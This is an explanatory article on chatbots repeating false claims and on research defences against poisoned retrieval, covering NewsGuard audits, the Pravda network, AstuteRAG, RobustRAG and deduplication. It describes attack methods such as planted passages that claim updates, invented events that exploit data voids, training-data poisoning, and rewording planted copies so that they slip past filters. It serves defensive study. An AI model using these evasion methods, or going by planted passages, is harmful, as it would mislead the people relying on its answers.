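One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12%. The chatbot read its source correctly, but its answer didn't match the BBC article.

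The researchers didn't plant false pages in this audit, so it can't show how the models would treat one. But they also altered a detail in some of the questions, which gives a closer comparison. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details and answered 55% of these questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out only 59% but answered 70% correctly, because its search often found the true facts anyway. Its final answers therefore overstate how well it spotted falsehoods.

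Assistants also differ in their access to publishers. Grok linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC restricts AI companies' use of its pages, so a company that respects the restriction may leave its model with weaker sources.

### Ten false claims, three ways of asking

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested the main chatbots regularly since 2024. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten claims from the company's catalogue of falsehoods spreading online. They give each chatbot 30 prompts, three for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes worded to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

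The analysts score each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. They count a response as misinformation even if it also urges caution. Non-responses roughly correspond to abstentions and misinformation to echoes, but nobody checks whether a false page reached the model.

NewsGuard published only averages until August 2025, when it first named the chatbots. The table converts the rates that The Decoder reported into numbers of responses.

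| Chatbot | Responses repeating a false claim, out of 30 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 10% |
| Gemini | 5 | 16.67% |
| Copilot | 11 | 36.67% |
| Mistral | 11 | 36.67% |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 40% |
| Meta AI | 12 | 40% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 46.67% |
| Inflection | 17 | 56.67% |

The ten chatbots repeated 35% of the claims on average, which implies that the other two, Grok and You.com, averaged about a third.

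The gap between Claude and Inflection is probably too wide to be chance, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two responses. The 30 prompts cover ten claims, each worded three ways, so accepting one more claim in all three wordings would change a chatbot's result by 10 percentage points, enough to move ChatGPT past Perplexity.

### Did the chatbots get worse?

According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of chatbot responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which lets chatbots answer questions they used to decline but also exposes them to unreliable pages. NewsGuard did not test this explanation by running the same models with search off.

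Debunks rose too, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that its broader fail rate, which counts non-responses as well as false claims, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved therefore depends on how bad a non-response is compared with a false answer.

The chatbots made more false claims partly because they stopped refusing prompts. In August 2024, they answered 69% of the prompts and made false claims on 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt with the same accuracy, the overall rate would have been 26% instead of 18%. The end of refusals could therefore account for about half of the 17-point increase, if the refused prompts were no harder than the rest.

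The increase also depends on which months are compared. NewsGuard's first monthly audit, described in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, found false claims in 90 of 300 responses. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 of 330 in June 2025, and its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a much lower rate for July.

| Audit | Chatbots | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks |
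|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. Each audit uses new claims, and some batches are probably harder than others. Non-responses fell much more steadily, so the evidence that chatbots stopped declining to answer is stronger than the evidence that they became more likely to accept false claims.

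NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, about the same as in June 2025. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May 2026, but the open summary of that edition gives no rate. The open summary for January doesn't break the rate down by chatbot. Results from 2025 do name individual chatbots, but the companies have since replaced many of the models tested.

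### What the NewsGuard rates measure

NewsGuard tests only claims that it already knows to be false, and a third of its prompts ask for misinformation, so a rate of 35% does not mean that a third of ordinary answers about the news are false. A chatbot that writes a fake news report on request has failed to refuse, but it has not been misled. The figures in *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) also measure compliance with requests. When asked to read out false claims, ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time, Gemini Live 50% and Amazon's Alexa+ never.

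The test is also harder because of its timing. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company tests claims in the month when they are spreading, and that the same prompts may get better answers later, once reliable reports exist. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints* states that the company flags high-risk claims before any public reporting or fact-check 73% of the time. Searches may therefore have had little accurate coverage to find for some of the tested claims. This approach is sensible for studying breaking news, but less useful for studying how models choose between a true page and a false one.

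NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells testing to AI companies and promotes its own answer service, NewsGuard AI, by citing its competitors' 35% rate. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The company says it has given researchers prompts and examples on request.

### Neutral and leading questions only

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. Researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025, but left out requests for misinformation. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

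The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the error. NPR counted mixed responses as failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the claim.

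The AI summaries shown above ordinary search results did worse. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the claims, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so what users see also depends on when the company chooses to display one.

NPR compared chatbots and summaries with plain search results. It counted a search as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim. Chatbots failed less often than plain search, and summaries more often. The comparison slightly favors search, because one good link among several false ones counts as a success even if the reader never opens it.

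Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the responses where it failed to debunk a claim. Those sources may have caused the failures, or a lack of good sources on those questions may have caused both the failures and the citations.

Google disputed the method. It argued that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. Microsoft replied that its answers draw on search results and that users should check the sources. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

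A chatbot that resists propaganda can still get everyday facts wrong. Claude had the lowest rate in NewsGuard's 2025 table, but a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that in October 2026 it gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers about how to vote, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT (covered in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 2026). In one case, Claude gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

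Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had run part of the study through Claude's programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared the interface with the public website and found similar results. Both sides were arguing about the software and instructions around the model, and a test of the finished product can't separate their effects from those of the model itself.

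### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to fill search results with false pages is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages, and produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% were non-responses. When asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, six chatbots presented the ban as fact, although there had been no ban. One of the six cited three articles from a single Pravda site.

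Only 56 of the 450 responses linked to the Pravda network, and some of those debunked the claim. About 151 responses repeated a false claim, so well over half of these had no link to Pravda. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which could explain most of the missing links. But Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere, so the other eight may have found the same claims in the original sources. The headline figure of 33% is the share of responses that repeated a claim Pravda had spread, whether or not the chatbot got it from Pravda.

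The network could also affect models through their training data, a tactic that some researchers call "LLM grooming". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training. A false claim learned this way would become part of a model's parametric knowledge, so removing the page from search results would not remove the claim from the model.

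### Too many false pages or too few true ones?

Alyukov and colleagues proposed that chatbots cite Pravda mainly because of "data voids", which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about. In April 2025 they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They ran each prompt on each chatbot in four separate sessions in Britain and four in Switzerland, which gave 416 responses.

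Only 21 responses, or 5%, supported a false claim. Another way to look at the result is by type of prompt:

| Prompts | Responses | Linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Matched to obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding the web had made Pravda influential in general, links to it should have appeared for all three types. Only four of the 34 responses with such links used them to support a false claim.

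The gap between 33% and 5% has several causes. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, asked them to write misinformation in a third of its prompts, and counted claims repeated with a caveat. The choice of claims can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 21 supporting responses had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate on those prompts would have been only 13%.

The evidence for data voids is also weaker than the total of 416 responses makes it seem. The widely debunked group contains just three prompts, and almost all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. More importantly, the researchers did not count how many reliable pages existed on each subject. The obscure prompts had fewer accurate pages on their subjects than the other prompts did, but their wording also matched Pravda's own stories. A search engine might rank those stories highly for either reason.

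Later studies have found that chatbots seldom cite Pravda directly. In November 2026, a NATO research centre published a study of 31,739 chatbot answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of sources linked to hostile states were to Pravda, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. German journalists found it in the answers to two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

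The language of the question mattered far more. In the Latvian part of the NATO study, 34.6% of answers in Russian cited a source linked to a hostile state, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. Most of these sources were long-established outlets such as Sputnik and the Russian foreign ministry. Citing such a source does not make an answer false, but answers in some languages seem to be less reliable. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that chatbots repeated false claims or gave no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese.

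Counting links probably underestimates the Pravda network's reach, since assistants can also pick up its claims from other sites. For example, after Copilot stopped quoting the network directly in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK.

An attacker can also combine flooding with a data void by inventing an event. No honest reporter has written about it, so every page on the subject is false until someone publishes a debunk. The attacker may need only a few articles, rather than millions, to dominate the search results for questions about the event.

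### Claims that are only days old

On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the falsehoods. NewsGuard found the claim in answers from Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. When NewsGuard asked again after fact-checkers had debunked the video, the tools cited the fact-checks. Microsoft explained that reliable information had been scarce at first.

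The change suggests that the outcome depended on the available pages rather than on a fixed tendency of the models. It isn't proof, because a company can also correct individual answers after bad publicity. Debunks don't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several chatbots both before and after it wrote about the false claims.

Publishing an invented fact makes it easier to trace where an answer came from. Thomas Germain's hot-dog-eating championship existed only in his blog post, so the chatbots that repeated his claim must have got it from that post or a copy. The test doesn't show why Claude did not repeat the claim. Claude's search may not have returned the post, or the model may have read it and treated it as implausible. No accurate page contradicted the post, so the test also provides little evidence of how chatbots handle conflicting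 sources.

### Separating search failures from model failures

The links under an answer are a poor record of what the model read. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. A model may also have read pages it did not cite.

Sometimes a wrong answer shows which step failed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports on another Full Fact test, in which researchers put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini once answered 12,210. It had taken the total up to August 1 (14,526) and subtracted the arrivals in July (2,316), but not those on August 1. Both figures were correct, so the error was in Gemini's calculation. The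 cause is less clear for DeepSeek, which named Keir Starmer as prime minister weeks after he had left office. It may have relied on an old page, or it may not have searched.

Researchers could settle most such cases with company logs. A useful log would show whether the assistant searched, what query it wrote, which passages reached the model and in what order, and what hidden instructions came with them. If the false claim never appeared in those passages, the model did not get it from retrieval. Otherwise, researchers could remove the claim, ask the question again several times and see whether the answer changed.

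Comparing two assistants takes one more step, which is to give each model the other's pages. Suppose that Assistant A repeats false claims on 40% of questions and Assistant B on 10%. With made-up results, the exchange might look like this:

| | Pages found by A | Pages found by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 40% | 15% |
| B's model | 35% | 10% |

Giving Assistant A's model the other assistant's pages lowers A's rate by 25 points, while replacing the model and keeping the pages lowers it by only 5. Assistant A would therefore benefit far more from a better search than from a better model. If the two effects were reversed, the model would be the main problem. An ordinary audit couldn't distinguish these cases, because it would show 40% and 10% in both.

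Researchers would have to save the pages when they ask each question, and ask it several times. In Full Fact's daily test, several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others.

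## Can susceptibility be lowered without making a model ignore good evidence?

Making a model harder to mislead may also make it harder to correct. Tests of a remedy therefore need to measure both how many planted answers it prevents and how many correct answers it loses when the documents are right.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, measured how often a model's memory conflicts with the results of an ordinary web search. They took about 1,000 questions, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten passages from Google for each, and compared its answers with its closed-book answers. The two answers conflicted, and one was correct, on 19.2% of the questions. The closed-book answer was correct in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer from the documents in 52.6%. A model that always relied on its memory, or always on the documents, would get about half of these conflicts wrong.

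Whether a defence is worth having depends on where the conflicts come from. If *f* is the share of conflicts in which the document is wrong, then

net gain = f × (false claims no longer followed) − (1 − f) × (true corrections no longer followed)

Suppose a defence cuts the share of false documents a model follows from 60% to 20%, and the share of true ones from 90% to 70%. It gains 40 points when the document is wrong and loses 20 when it is right, so it helps overall only if more than a third of the conflicts come from wrong documents. It would help on the web searches above, where *f* was 47.4%, but do harm at a company help desk where most conflicts arise because the model's knowledge is out of date. The formula counts both kinds of error equally, but an operator who is more worried about planted answers could give them more weight.

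### Telling the model to be sceptical

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to examine the documents critically. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested this under the name InstructRAG, along with two more elaborate methods, AstuteRAG and RobustRAG. They planted one poisoned passage per question and used six of their eight models. The table averages the attack success rate over their five kinds of poisoned passage and three question collections.

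| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 70% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 60% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 40% | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 21% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 20% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 17% | 43% | 9% |

The same instruction to be sceptical prevented more than two thirds of the successful attacks on GPT-5-mini but almost none of those on Mistral-7B. Such an instruction presumably helps only if the model follows it and has enough knowledge to assess the evidence. A developer who tested the prompt on one model would therefore learn little about how well it works on another.

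The wording of the false passage mattered too. On Natural Questions, the instruction cut the success rate of bare assertions against GPT-4o-mini from 49% to 21%, but passages that denied the true answer still succeeded on 46% of the questions, and passages that claimed an update succeeded on 41%. Both kinds of passage include a reason for the disagreement, which may be enough for a model to accept them when it is checking for one.

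Instructions aimed at repetition have a similar weakness. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources and disregard mere repetition, but this usually did not restore the models' original preferences. The instruction reduced the advantage of a table shown twice under one user's name more than that of a table posted by two users, so the models distinguished the two cases to some extent. A prompt can also make a model too skeptical, and a note about reprinted news stories made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims along with false ones.

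### Checking documents against the model's own knowledge

AstuteRAG, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, makes the comparison between memory and documents explicit:

1. The model writes down what it already knows about the question as a short passage, or writes nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The software adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as coming from memory or from outside.
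3. The model sorts the passages into groups that agree with each other and drops irrelevant material. It can repeat this step.
4. The model proposes one answer for each group and picks the most reliable, considering where the information came from, how thorough it is and how many passages support it.

In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage the model wrote from memory named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage seemed to agree, but four others named Jason Lee. The model grouped the two names separately and correctly chose Lee. It can therefore reject an answer from its own memory, which it could not do if it simply preferred closed-book answers.

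AstuteRAG chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts, whereas always trusting the same side would have been right about half the time. In a test where all five passages retrieved for each question were unhelpful, Claude's accuracy with ordinary retrieval was more than 50 points below its closed-book level. AstuteRAG brought it back close to that level.

The method's success against planted passages depended heavily on the model. The attack success rate was only 4 to 12% on GPT-5.2 across all kinds of passages and question collections, but 31 to 77% on GPT-5-mini. The method made almost no difference on DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues warn that it needs a model that reasons and follows instructions well, but that can't fully explain the differences, since the method protected the small Llama model better than GPT-5-mini. Some models may also do worse because they often write no passage in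 the first step, which leaves only the retrieved ones to compare. Even Claude wrote an average of 0.69 passages per question when allowed one.

The GPT-5.2 result is also weak evidence about genuine corrections, because the questions concerned settled facts that the system had answered correctly before the attack, so going back to the original answer was always right. Where the model's memory is wrong, a comparison with it can discard correct answers, as Setiawan found when a closed-book check discarded half of them.

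One way to reject less good evidence is to remove a passage only when the model is confident that it's wrong. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built such a check into a system with two other filters. The model answers from memory, judges each passage separately, and removes only those that strongly contradict its answer without evidence of a genuine update. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check removed none of the 50 genuine passages. It couldn't identify the 30 planted passages either, but the other two filters removed all of them.

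Those filters are easier to evade. One of them looks for passages that open with the user's question, as many planted passages do. When the attacker rephrased the opening, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 3% to 32%. Adding the memory check lowered it to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. On HotpotQA, however, adding the check raised the original attack's success rate from 12% to 31%, because it also threw out genuine passages.

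### Answering from each passage separately

A persuasive passage can affect how a model reads everything else in the context. RobustRAG prevents this by keeping the passages apart. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe the following procedure:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into separate groups, which may contain just one passage each.
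2. Have the model answer the question once for each group.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each keyword.
4. Keep the keywords with high counts and have the model write a final answer from them, without showing it the passages again.

Each keyword counts only once per answer, so a passage can't gain influence by repeating a claim. In a second version, the model writes a single answer word by word, and the software combines the next-word probabilities the model computes from each group. Because a probability can't exceed 1, each group's influence is limited there too.

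The following made-up example uses five passages about season 4 of *Chicago Fire*, which has 23 episodes. The model answers from one passage at a time and reports whatever number that passage gives.

| Passages | Answers of 23 | Answers of 24 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 true, 1 false | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| 2 true, 3 false copies | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| 1 true, 1 false, 3 irrelevant | 1 | 1 | Tie |

A single false passage loses the vote however convincing it is, but three copies of it win, even though the copies add no evidence. The last row shows that false passages can win without being a majority of the context, because irrelevant passages aren't counted in the vote. This matters in practice because Wang and colleagues found that roughly 70% of the passages from their Google searches did not directly contain the correct answer, so on average only one or two passages in five would count towards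 it.

Xiang and colleagues state the same limit: without other reliable knowledge, the useful genuine passages must outnumber the malicious ones. Where that condition holds by a wide enough margin, they can prove that an attack will fail. For a question with correct answer *a*, the guarantee is

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every reply r′ that the attacker could cause

Here *M* scores a reply as 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so τ = 1 means the reply stays correct no matter what the attacker writes in up to a fixed number of passages. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and guaranteed a correct answer for 38%. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly without an attack and guaranteed none. The evaluation mostly assumes one malicious passage among ten.

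In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues on Natural Questions, the five kinds of passage succeeded against undefended Mistral-7B on 50 to 89% of the questions. Separating the passages with RobustRAG lowered this to 16 to 20%. Denials and invented experts lost nearly all of their advantage, as expected if each passage has only one vote. On HotpotQA, the rates with RobustRAG were higher, at 34 to 39%, but again nearly the same for every kind of passage. Some of these successes may not be due to the attack, since models sometimes give the planted answer on HotpotQA without one.

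### What these methods cost without an attack

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on ordinary web search results, to which they had added nothing. The table shows the share of correct answers across four question collections.

| Model | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 58.8% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
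| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 56.1% | 45.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 56.7% | 53.0% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 40.2% | 48.3% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 51.3% |

AstuteRAG improved on ordinary retrieval for all four models. With Claude, it kept its advantage even where most of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so its protection did not come from ignoring good evidence. But these results come from its developers, and the bad passages were ordinary search failures rather than text written to deceive.

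RobustRAG lowered accuracy for three of the four models, most of all for Gemini, which often refused to answer under this method. Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer a question that needs facts from two of them. Putting the passages in larger groups would let the model combine more facts, but one malicious passage could then corrupt the whole group's answer.

InstructRAG helped the three larger models and hurt the smallest. In this test, the model had to explain how the passages led to its answer, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues describe InstructRAG as a set of sceptical instructions. The two sets of results may therefore come from somewhat different prompts.

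Bin Munir and colleagues tested RobustRAG with different thresholds for how many of the separate answers must contain a keyword before the system keeps it. With planted passages present, a threshold of 0.2 gave 36.7% correct answers on Natural Questions and an attack success rate of 6.7%. Raising it to 0.5 cut correct answers to 23.3% without lowering the attack success rate. A stricter setting can therefore lose correct answers without adding protection, although the researchers tested each setting on only 30 questions and used a simplified way of extracting keywords. With 50 retrieved passages, the method also needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, compared with one for ordinary retrieval.

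### When half of the passages are false

Jiao and colleagues tested two of these methods when several of ten passages were planted. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over three question collections.

| Model | Defence | 3 of 10 planted | 5 of 10 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 25% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | InstructRAG | 24% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | RobustRAG | 27% | 33% |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 71% | 81% |
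| Llama-2-13B | InstructRAG | 38% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | RobustRAG | 28% | 70% |

On Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG worked well against three planted passages but poorly against five, much as we would expect from the voting example. On GPT-4o, it gave no protection in either case.

InstructRAG made GPT-4o far more vulnerable when half of the passages were false. If the prompt asks for an explanation that connects the passages to the answer, five false passages that support each other may make the wrong answer easier to explain. Dahal and Xiong also found that a defence can lead a model to give planted answers that it did not give without the defence.

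### Training a model to disregard repetition

Training can change how a model weighs evidence without adding instructions to every prompt. Schuster and colleagues tried it on Gemma-3-4B. They kept one frozen copy of the model, the teacher, and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimised this loss:

L = λ · D(f_t(C_U) ‖ f_s(C_U)) + (1 − λ) · D(f_t(C_U) ‖ f_s(C_R))

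The teacher's answer probabilities are f_t and the student's are f_s. *C_U* is a prompt in which each table appears once, and *C_R* is the same prompt with one table repeated. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition. With λ set to 0.2, the second term had four times the weight of the first.

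Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 40% when each table appears once. The student does the same, but gives A 70% when its table appears twice. The first term is zero and the second is about 0.19, for a total loss of about 0.15. Training lowers the loss by moving the 70% back towards 40%.

The researchers trained the student model on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They combined the training with a prompt to consider the credibility of sources. When a government agency was compared with an unattributed claim, repeating the unattributed claim shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points originally and by 9.55 points after training. The model's original preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept 72.5% of that preference. When the agency was compared with social media users, the effect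 of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

This is a good result on both counts, but the goal is narrow because the loss rewards the student for keeping the teacher's preferences, whether or not they lead to the truth. The trained model also gave less weight to a second table when it came from a different user, who in the real world may have checked the fact independently. All the tables were fictional, so the test could not show whether the model had become worse at recognising real corroboration.

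### Training for both resistance and acceptance

Training a model only to resist persuasion is likely to make it reject good arguments too. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) examined this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, using arguments in conversation rather than retrieved documents. They generated debates between models and used them to train models when to change an answer and when to keep it. Models trained only to resist persuasion did badly at accepting it, and vice versa. Models trained to do both performed best on a mixture of good and bad arguments.

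Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, apply a related idea to retrieval and add abstention. They sort training questions by whether the model knows the answer from memory and whether the documents contain it. They train the model to answer if either source is sufficient and to reply "I don't know" if neither is. In the last case, they count even a correct guess as wrong during training.

To teach this, they add two small components to the model. One estimates from the question alone whether there is support for an answer, and the other does so from the question and documents together. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported" (*S*), "unsupported" (*U*) and "uncertain" (Ω). The conflict between them is

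κ = m_memory(S) · m_documents(U) + m_memory(U) · m_documents(S)

and the training example receives the weight

w = 1 + γ · κ · (1 − m_documents(Ω))

where γ sets how much conflict matters. If the memory estimate is 0.7 supported and 0.1 unsupported, and the document estimate is 0.2 and 0.6, then κ = 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44. The document estimate leaves 0.2 for uncertainty, so with γ = 1 the weight is about 1.35. If the document estimate were mostly uncertain, at 0.05 supported and 0.15 unsupported, the weight would be only about 1.02. The model thus learns most from clear disagreements and little from vague ones.

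The table compares ERA with an earlier training method, Divide-Then-Align, and with a simple cutoff. The cutoff withholds an answer unless the model assigns it at least a 90% probability of being true.

| Model | Method | Correct when only the documents have the answer | Correct when only memory has it | Abstains when neither has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% cutoff | 0.1% | 1.4% | 99.0% |
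| Qwen3-8B | Divide-Then-Align | 31.9% | 38.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ERA | 45.4% | 60.6% | 40.8% |
| Llama 8B | 90% cutoff | 13.0% | 30.0% | 77.9% |
| Llama 8B | Divide-Then-Align | 32.2% | 51.0% | 59.6% |
| Llama 8B | ERA | 36.7% | 50.4% | 75.9% |

The trade-off is most extreme in the first row, where Qwen with the cutoff almost never answered without support but also made almost no use of documents that contained the answer. ERA did much better overall. On Qwen, it answered more questions correctly than Divide-Then-Align but abstained less often when it should have. On Llama, its main gain was in abstention.

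Both trained models still failed to use the documents on more than half of the questions that only the documents could answer. On Llama, a looser cutoff based on the average probability of the words in the answer scored 39.2% on those questions, slightly better than ERA, but abstained on only 31.4% of the unanswerable ones.

Most of the bad passages in these tests lacked the answer rather than giving a false one, so ERA's results are better evidence that training can improve abstention than that it can stop a model from repeating planted answers. Shin and colleagues did include altered passages in a separate test on news events from 2010 to 2025. ERA's combined score for answering correctly was about twice Divide-Then-Align's, but that score doesn't separate resistance to the altered passages from success with the genuine ones.

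### Removing duplicates without removing corroboration

If repeated text misleads models, a system could delete duplicates before the model reads them. In the voting example, this would leave one false passage and two true ones, so the true passages would win. But if the two true passages were reprints of one article, the system would delete one of them as well, and the vote would be tied.

Exact copies are the easiest kind of repetition to filter out. Jiao and colleagues delete a passage if its vector is almost identical to that of a higher-ranked one (a cosine similarity of at least 0.98). When they added near-identical copies of correct passages to ordinary search results, accuracy stayed at 90%.

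Reworded copies survive this step, so the system then sorts the remaining passages into groups with similar meanings. It gives each group of three or more a suspicion score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) × compactness

Compactness is high when the passages in a group closely resemble each other. The system deletes the group with the highest score. Five planted passages written for one question closely resemble each other, but so do five honest reports that answer it directly. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages, the system deleted an average of 3.56 passages per question from such groups, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Jiao and colleagues leave open how to tell malicious coordination from legitimate agreement.

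An attacker who knows the rule can also work around it. When Jiao and colleagues split the planted passages into two differently worded groups, the attack succeeded against their own defence 6% of the time, compared with 76% without the defence. Choosing planted passages that resembled each other less rathe success rate to 23%, compared with 77% without the defence. The defence still gave considerable protection, but the attacker gained by making the passages look more independent, and passages that genuinely corroborate each other look independent too.

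*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* lists frequency and confirmation across sources among AstuteRAG's criteria for choosing an answer, so copies of a false claim that pass as separate sources could make it more likely to choose that claim.

Both approaches use similarity as a substitute for independence. What a system needs to know is the chance that one report copied another. Suppose that a report makes a certain claim with a probability of 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The first report then multiplies the odds in the claim's favour by 4. If a second report has a probability *c* of being a copy of the first, it multiplies them by

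(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | × 4 |
| 50% | × 1.5 |
| 90% | × 1.07 |
| 100% | × 1 |

Counting every passage assumes the first row, while deleting every similar passage assumes the last. Even a rough estimate of *c* would do better than either, and the calculation shows that a second report quickly loses its value as copying becomes more likely. We can't estimate *c* from wording alone, because a language model can disguise a copy and two honest reporters may describe the same event in nearly the same words. Publication times, shared ownership and links to an original report would help, but an attacker can forge some of these, as with the false date that got around the rule ranking newer documents higher. Schuster and colleagues therefore warn against removing duplicates without considering their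 sources.
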